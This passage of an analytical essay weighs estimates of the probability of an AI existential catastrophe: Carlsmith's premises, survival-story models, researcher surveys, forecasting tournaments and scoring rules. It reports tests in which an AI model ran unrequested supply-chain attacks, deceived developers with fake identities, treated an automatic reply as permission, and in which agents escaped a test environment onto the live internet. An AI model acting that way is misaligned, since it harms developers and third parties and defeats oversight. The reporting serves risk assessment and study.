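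In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and futures in which people survive with permanently ruined prospects. The estimate was his own judgement, not the result of a calculation. It has a clear meaning as a report of his credence, but someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 cannot tell from the number where they disagree with him.

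### Carlsmith's six premises

Splitting the catastrophe into steps, as Hellman did for nuclear war, is one way to locate such disagreements. Carlsmith (2021) did this for an AI catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or military strategy. The systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power could help them. He gave his credence in each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

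| Premise | Credence | Running product | Does it forecast human decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Partly, because progress depends on how much research people fund |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Partly, because incentives depend on what people want AI to do |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to release | 40% | 20.8% | Partly, because laws, liability and public anger affect what looks attractive |
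| Some released systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Largely, because someone has to release them despite earlier warnings |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Largely, because people may manage to contain it |
| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No, this is mainly a judgement of value |

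The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith's reasons are largely forecasts of how people will act. He expected AI systems to misbehave on a small scale before they did a trillion dollars of damage, so damage on that scale would mean people had not responded adequately. He also expected companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid such a costly mistake. But he thought some developers would be much less careful than others, and he was pessimistic about international cooperation, citing climate change.

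A forecast of this kind concerns whether any of many developers will release a dangerous system, rather than whether one particular government will order an attack. If twenty companies decided independently, and each had a 10% chance of releasing such a system, the chance of at least one release would be about 88%. Real companies watch each other, but Carlsmith thought this would make releases more likely, since careful companies would feel pressure to keep up with careless ones. Someone could therefore be fairly confident that a company will release a dangerous system without knowing which one.

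Evidence about whether people could contain the damage afterwards is harder to find, because they have never had to contain anything like it. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into complete disempowerment, partly because that sum is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of humanity losing control for good.

### How stable the 5% was

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. His credence had a clear meaning, but given these admissions, there is little reason to treat it as precise. He published it anyway because he thought people could disagree more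 productively over numbers than over a phrase like "significant risk". Sherman Kent gave odds for a similar reason.

Long chains of premises can make an estimate too low. A cautious person who never gives any premise more than 80% can give an argument with six premises at most 26%, and one with ten premises at most 11%, whatever the evidence. Carlsmith checked for this problem by restating his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that he had avoided the problem.

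Estimators can also easily forget what the earlier premises imply. To judge whether humanity would lose control, they have to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and earlier warnings have failed. If they picture today's world instead, their estimate may be too low.

The conclusion can be true even when a premise is false, for example if scientists build a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios. He left out catastrophes in which people use AI against each other.

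In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new credences for the premises. Faster technical progress alone could not explain the increase, because certainty about both of the first two premises would have raised the product only to 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about the later premises or about scenarios outside the argument. Readers cannot tell which, and without the credences the new figure is harder to examine than the old one.

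Events since then bear on several premises at once. Carlsmith used the term "warning shots" for early misbehaviour such as an AI system breaking out of a controlled environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Such a case is evidence that safe systems are hard to build, but it may also frighten people into acting. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises someone's credence that safe systems are hard to build from 40% to 60%, but lowers their credence in the trillion dollars of damage from 65% to 45%. The product of the two rises only from 26% to 27%, even though the person has learned a good deal about both the technology and the people in charge of it.

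### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approached the question from the other side in 2025. They asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and described four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
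- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They treated these as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *T*, *C*, *A* and *O* stand for the success of each layer, and ¬ means "not", then

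P(doom) = P(¬*T*) × P(¬*C* | ¬*T*) × P(¬*A* | ¬*T*, ¬*C*) × P(¬*O* | ¬*T*, ¬*C*, ¬*A*).

P(doom) is an informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The table shows some of the examples Cappelen and colleagues calculated. The percentage for each layer is the chance that it saves humanity if the earlier layers have failed.

| Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
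|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The chance of each layer failing is nine times higher in the last row than in the first, but the chance of destruction is 6,561 times higher. Cappelen and colleagues thought the first row was too optimistic and that the risk was at least 5%. To put the risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become extremely powerful.

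This usefully challenges anyone who dismisses catastrophe as speculation, because relying on survival also involves assumptions about the future. But the percentages in the table are only examples, with no special support. Giving every layer 50% isn't neutral, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as with the principle of indifference. Giving 50% to each of Carlsmith's six premises instead would make the risk only 1.6%.

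The debate about alignment shows what better support might look like. Cappelen and colleagues argued that AI systems would compete with humans for resources and control. The philosopher Rory Svarc objected that countries also have conflicting goals and do not usually destroy each other. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, and that humans may be unable to deter far more powerful systems. The disagreement is partly about whether conflicts between countries are a suitable reference class for a conflict between people and powerful AI.

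The 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% cover different periods and outcomes, though the numbers are close. Carlsmith stopped at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues considered a few thousand years. If a constant yearly risk produced a 5% chance of catastrophe between 2021 and 2070, it would produce about a 96% chance over 3,000 years. If AI systems took over government but left people free in their personal lives, Cappelen and colleagues would say humanity had survived, whereas Carlsmith might count that as permanent disempowerment.

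### Putting a probability on a ban

A ban on AI research would be a collective choice, and Cappelen and colleagues gave it a probability, as they did the other layers. In their account, governments would first have to agree that the danger was serious, and then give up the benefits of stronger AI. They would also have to trust their rivals to do the same, since a country that stopped alone would fall behind and still face the risk.

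Cappelen and colleagues thought that accidents could bring governments together, but that an accident large enough to persuade everyone was less likely than a small one. The loss of the *Hindenburg* helped end the development of airships, and nuclear accidents slowed the building of reactors. But governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year, or polluting machines in general, though air pollution kills about 7 million. Two other commentators, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that anger over lost jobs might lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues replied that such unrest had usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, and that unrest in one country has little effect on policy in another.

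These cases make a ban easier to think about but don't support a particular number. The ban in the model also has to hold for thousands of years, and none of the precedents has lasted nearly that long.

The number is also of little use to governments deciding whether to impose a ban. If each layer is given 50% and no technical barrier appears, the chance of destruction is zero with a successful ban and 25% without one. A government needs a probability for each policy, just as Kennedy needed separate figures for the air strike and the blockade. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that the probability of doom given a safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the overall figure.

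Even those two figures are incomplete, because governments can only attempt a ban. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) calls uncertainty about a choice's outcome "option uncertainty". He suggests that nuclear accidents may have discouraged research that would have made reactors safer. An attempted ban could similarly hold back research on controlling AI, and somebody might build a powerful system anyway. That system might also take the attempt as evidence that humans threatened it.

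Suppose a failed attempt at a ban would raise the chance of destruction from 25% to 40%. If the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the remaining risk is 40% × (1 − *q*), which is lower than 25% only if *q* is above 37.5%. The four-layer formula can represent this if someone chooses the later percentages with the failed attempt in mind, but the model contains no reminder to do so.

### Missing stories and connected layers

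Humanity might also survive in a way that the four stories omit. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many superhumanly intelligent systems, where those with safe goals might restrain the dangerous ones without people having to detect and disable them. Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, while a chain of premises like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, and he recommends using both.

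Cappelen and colleagues accepted both points and were willing to add a fifth story, but doubted that their method overestimated the risk by much. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend might not come. The list would be incomplete, but the friend would rarely stay away for a reason you had missed.

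The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can list the reasons for missing a party from having seen many friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. Dung's bounds enclose the true answer only if both use the same definition of catastrophe and the same period, and if the credences that go into them are sound. The risk therefore can't be assumed to lie between Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% from giving each survival story an even chance.

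Grossi thinks the missing stories prevent any overall estimate. If an extra layer for unknown stories has a 50% chance of saving humanity, the 6.25% falls to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, it falls to 0.39%. He argues that because nobody knows how many such stories there are, we can state the probability of doom only by assuming a figure for the unknown ones. He calls this uncertainty about which possibilities exist "state-space uncertainty".

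This is a strong objection to treating 6.25% as a best estimate, but someone could still use that number as an upper bound if the figures for the four known stories are right. Keynes would probably have agreed with Grossi, because the evidence does not determine a single number. Anyone acting on the estimate could use a range, but would then have to justify its limits.

Grossi also argues that the layers depend on each other. People might use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and this would fail if they could not align the overseeing systems. He supposes that half of the possible methods of oversight rely on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and P(doom) rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the methods rely on aligned AI and another third on a ban, P(doom) rises to 10.4%.

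These figures do not quite fit Grossi's own assumptions. He says that alignment would guarantee the kind of oversight that relies on it, so if alignment has a 50% chance, that oversight must have at least a 50% chance too, not 25%. The published replies to critics do not discuss his commentary, but Cappelen and colleagues had already defined each layer's chance as its chance once the earlier layers have failed. A 50% estimate for oversight that follows this definition already allows for the loss of aligned watchers.

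The danger is that people will state the chances without really imagining the earlier failures. Suppose that competition between AI companies will be either mild or fierce, with equal probability. Each layer has a 90% chance of working if competition is mild and 10% if it is fierce, and within each case the layers are independent. Before anyone knows which case holds, each layer has a 50% chance. Multiplying four failures of 50% gives 6.25%, but the correct answer is

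0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%.

The failure of the first layer is evidence of fierce competition, so the chance that the second will work should fall from 50% to 18%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer once they are revised this way. Estimates for Carlsmith's premises must also take the earlier premises into account, since a world that has ignored several warnings is probably worse than average at responding to the next one.

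### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate can also go wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *S* the statement that the argument is sound. A calculation gives only P(*X* | *S*), whereas the probability we want is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*X* | ¬*S*) P(¬*S*).

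In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1 in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

The correction matters most when an estimate is very low. It gives us reason to distrust the optimist's 0.01% in the table of survival stories, because even a small chance that the model has left out something dangerous could add more than that to the risk. It makes less difference to Carlsmith's 5%, which it could raise or lower. Applying the correction still requires judgement, since somebody has to estimate how likely a flaw is and how likely the catastrophe would be if there were one.

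Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in the background theory, the model and the arithmetic. They cite research suggesting that with enough scrutiny, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers, and a paper can contain a serious mistake without being retracted. The papers on survival stories contain small arithmetic errors. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of holding should put the risk between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% as roughly a 33% increase, when it is 50%. Neither error undermines the argument around it, but both were published even though the calculations are easy to check.

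### What repeated runs can measure

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation many times and count how often it acts in a certain way, though they can't rerun the century to count how often it ends in catastrophe. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind. In a simulated computer environment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will use. The targets were outside its task, and nobody had asked it to attack them.

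According to Help Net Security, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

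These frequencies are subject to sampling error. If each model had 48 runs, for instance, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol would produce the reported percentages, and the margin of error on Astra's rate would be about 13 percentage points either way. More runs would narrow that margin, but no one can run repeated trials to reduce the uncertainty in Carlsmith's 40%.

But more runs would only give a better estimate of the rate in that test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and it warned that a model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated. The results also depend heavily on the situation chosen. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, whereas AISI found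 that Astra behaved worse than Sol. Both results can be accurate, because the models faced different situations.

Even a perfect test result may not hold under other conditions. In December 2026, AISI reported that Astra and a newer version of it had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences from a real attack, including the absence of human defenders and a set-up mistake that let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

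Tests of AI models sometimes reach the real world by accident. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through hacking exercises on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its finding of 19 instances in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, sometimes aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. The average was about one instance for every six runs, but it combines results from different models and networks, so it isn't the rate for any one model. It also comes from hacking exercises, which few users give these models.

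The number of attacks in the real world depends partly on how often people put a model in situations like the one tested. Suppose that people start a million sessions with an AI agent every day, that one session in 100,000 offers an opportunity like the one in AISI's simulation, that the model attacks in 29.2% of those sessions, and that safeguards stop 99% of attacks. There will then be about one successful attack a month. If companies decide to let the same model manage so much more software that one session in 1,000 offers the opportunity, there will be about three successful attacks a day.

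Within the test, the 29.2% comes closer to meeting Bunge's standard than any other figure for AI catastrophe. A language model usually picks its words at random, so two runs can start identically and end differently. If Bunge accepted this as a chance process, he could treat 29.2% as an estimate of a real propensity, even though the attack involves planning and deception. The runs also come much closer than the years of European history to meeting von Mises's requirements for a collective, because each run can start unaffected by the last.

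Even if Bunge accepted a computer's random numbers as random, he might still object to this propensity, because he disliked tying propensities to experimental set-ups. It depends on the model, the instructions, the simulated environment and the way the model draws its words. If the testers made the model always choose the most likely word, its runs would vary much less, and the rate of attacks might change. But Bunge's own example of the two keys treated a probability as a joint property of a person, the keys and the locks, so he could hardly refuse to treat this probability as a joint property of a model and its surroundings.

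He could accept the 29.2% without accepting Carlsmith's 5%. Repeated runs could help estimate how often a released system would seek power in a given situation, which is one part of one premise. But the runs do not repeat OpenAI's decision to release Astra, which the company made once, after considering its own test results and what its competitors were doing.

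## AI catastrophe estimates from surveys and tournaments

Carlsmith broke his estimate into premises so that readers could dispute them one at a time. In most surveys, people give only a final probability. Researchers can collect thousands of answers this way, but they learn much less about the reasoning behind them.

### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues in the field. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that advances in AI would ever wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as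 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0 and 70%. AI Impacts asked about the danger in four ways, and DailyAI reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher.

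The median doubled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. One possible reason is that people like round numbers. If few respondents give answers between 5% and 10%, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes half. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of the 1,489 answers were at least 10%. A few people changing their minds could therefore have produced much of the rise in the median.

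Nobody knows what the other 90% of the people invited would have said. About 760 people, equal to 4% of the addresses on the list, gave an answer of at least 10%. The true share would be 4% if everyone who did not answer thought the risk was lower, and 96% if they all thought it was at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the conclusion that about half of AI researchers see a risk of at least 10% depends on respondents being similar to those who did not answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was.

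AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from. Those researchers know more about the newest systems but have more to gain from building them. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026.

### A tournament in which few people changed their minds

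In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect forecasts that were more than first impressions. AI experts, superforecasters and others spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust all such estimates, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they call the tournament the best exercise of its kind to date.

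The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. According to the institute's report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

Bayes' theorem helps to explain this. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have needed evidence about eight times as likely to turn up if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The participants had no such evidence and could only offer arguments about facts that both groups already knew. A follow-up study found that many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Two analysts in the 1930s could have disagreed in the same way about whether rearmament was a sign of aggression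 or of fear.

If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the specialists, because specialists have often done worse than trained forecasters. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that closed within months. When Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts after 25 years, specialists did better than other people on nuclear proliferation but not on border changes, and nobody knows which of those subjects AI extinction resembles more.

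### Forecasts of mass deaths in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work.

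| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

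These forecasts cannot replace the earlier medians because they cover different outcomes. A catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's people would count for the LEAP panel, but it would not be extinction and might not be permanent disempowerment. If AI systems permanently took power without killing anyone, that would count for AI Impacts but not for the panel or the tournament.

| Who answered | Outcome | Time limit | Median |
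|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
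| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The panel also considered much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability of at least one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, so they do not give low probabilities to everything bad about AI. If such an event does happen, both groups thought there was a one in four chance of it coming by 2031. If that condition means an event by 2050, multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 16% chance of one by 2031, a forecast that people will be able to check in a few years.

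### How the wording changes the answer

The institute has also tested how much the form of a question affects the answers. The pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In a survey of 912 American college graduates, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

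titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to numbers a person has just seen. Examples such as lightning suggest very small chances. But the percentage version has an anchor too, since people seldom use percentages below 1 in daily life. The experiment does not show which answer is better. It does show that most of these people had no settled credence for the researchers to find, because someone who really was 2% confident would have written "1 in 50".

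People may also avoid small numbers out of modesty. In titotal's example, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. AI researchers know far more about AI than Ed does about volcanoes, but if they reason in the same way, they have no scientific estimate to check their answers against.

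The choice of audience can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who chose to attend a Harvard talk about the danger of AI. Before the talk, their mean answer to a version of the 2023 question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Any of these differences could have raised the answers, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

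A lower threshold for "catastrophic" also raises the numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The LEAP panel's estimate for the same date was 1% or less, but the study counted smaller events as catastrophes. Its examples were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Five years of such losses, if AI were responsible, would pass the financial threshold even if nobody died.

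The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 as if it were an ordinary probability. It corrected this after titotal objected, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panelists had been asked to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Someone who answers 23% expects most of the panel to disagree, and might think the chance of rapid progress is close to zero. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 23% to combine the panel's slow and rapid forecasts into a single risk.

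### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or relying on personal judgement, which a good track record can support. They think all three methods fail for extinction caused by AI.

Past cases work well for car insurance. An insurer's estimate may change by about 20% depending on which group of drivers it counts, and the insurer can tolerate that variation. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference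 class, and that AI catastrophe differs from wars and elections in this respect only by degree.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, suggests starting with a low probability that AI will destroy the world, because most technologies have not. He would then raise it, because AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. This is a sensible way to begin, but the record of past technologies supports only the low starting point. He puts the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%, and nearly all of that comes from the adjustment, which is what people disagree about.

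A reliable theory can make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and none big enough to end civilisation, but they know how frequency falls as size increases and can extend the pattern to larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also take an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes gives a probability of exactly two thirds that he will catch a burglar on a certain night. He has worked out that the man is breaking into houses to find a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. The burglar's acts are deliberate, but Holmes understands his plan, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds the jewel.

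A pattern is much harder to extend when it depends on what people do. titotal tries it with terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks in which attacks become steadily less frequent as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, since the trend has to be extended about seven orders of magnitude beyond the data and its slope varied from 1.5 to 3 over the period studied. Over that distance, switching between those two slopes changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion. There are far fewer deaths from AI to plot, and the systems involved were much weaker than the ones people fear.

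### Judgement without a record

The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found speculation rather than models. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

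Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They think the existing estimates are meaningful but lack justification, though this could change, and that companies and scholars may use them in the meantime. Their standard is stricter for governments, which they think should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Bunge would have disagreed with them in principle, because he thought no amount of evidence could give the event a probability.

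Alexander directs his main argument at people who share Bunge's view. He imagines that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. If the team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relies on its figures makes better decisions than one who doesn't, then, he argues, the number does everything a probability should do. He says anyone who still refuses the word can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

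This works for impeachments because the team has a record on similar questions. It works less well for AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with the example of a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His election record would not convince anyone. *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from Cosmos Institute, adds that changing the word does not lower the standard. The number is either a rough guide, which people should stop multiplying by the value of humanity's future, or a serious input to policy, which needs strong support.

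Numbers still have an advantage over words because they show how large a risk someone has in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Without that figure, nobody would have known how unusual her optimism was. Narayanan and Kapoor take the confusion this caused as a reason to give up on numbers, but they also say that 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. That implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%, which would be hard to express as clearly in words.

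Stating beliefs as numbers also makes mistakes in them easier to find. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone black out a large country's power grid, and that such an attack would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000. These figures cannot all be right, because 1% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her total. The inconsistency would have been hard to notice if she had only said that the risk was negligible but a blackout would worry her. Correcting it would make her estimates consistent, but they could still be wrong.

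### Can anyone catch an exaggerated 1%?

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that track records could not expose people who exaggerate small risks, even if there were comparable events to score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for an event whose true probability is 1 in a million. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

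They consider the Brier score and the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is −ln *r*, where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call the floor ε, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. F and G differ only on events with *p* below ε, and on each of those G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is

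ε³/3 under the Brier score, and about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score.

With ε = 0.01, the disadvantage is about 0.0000003 for the Brier score and 0.000025 for the logarithmic score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to detect the disadvantage is proportional to the variance of the scores divided by the square of the disadvantage, and so to 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore estimate that about a trillion forecasts are needed with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

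The calculation has the right powers of ε but leaves out the constants. Restoring them raises the number of forecasts needed to about 2 trillion under the Brier score and 2 billion under the logarithmic score. The calculation also assumes that F and G forecast different events, which greatly increases the number needed. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, so most of the luck would cancel out when their scores are compared.

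| Forecasts needed from each | F and G forecast different events | F and G forecast the same events |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | About 2 billion | About 110,000 |
| Brier score | About 2 trillion | About 80,000 |

Most of the questions counted in even the smaller figures are useless, since only about one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A tester who could pick out those events would need around a thousand of them. G would give each one 1% and so expect about ten to happen, while F would expect about five. A tester would need even fewer events to catch someone who says 1% about things that practically never happen, because if 300 independent events each had a 1% probability, the chance that none of them would happen is only about 5%.

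So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Their argument is much stronger for the smallest numbers and for AI itself. Testing a forecast of 1 in a million in the same way would require 3 million events, and nobody has even 300 possible extinctions to score. A tester would have to use other rare events, such as coups in stable countries, and argue that people who forecast those well also forecast AI catastrophes well.

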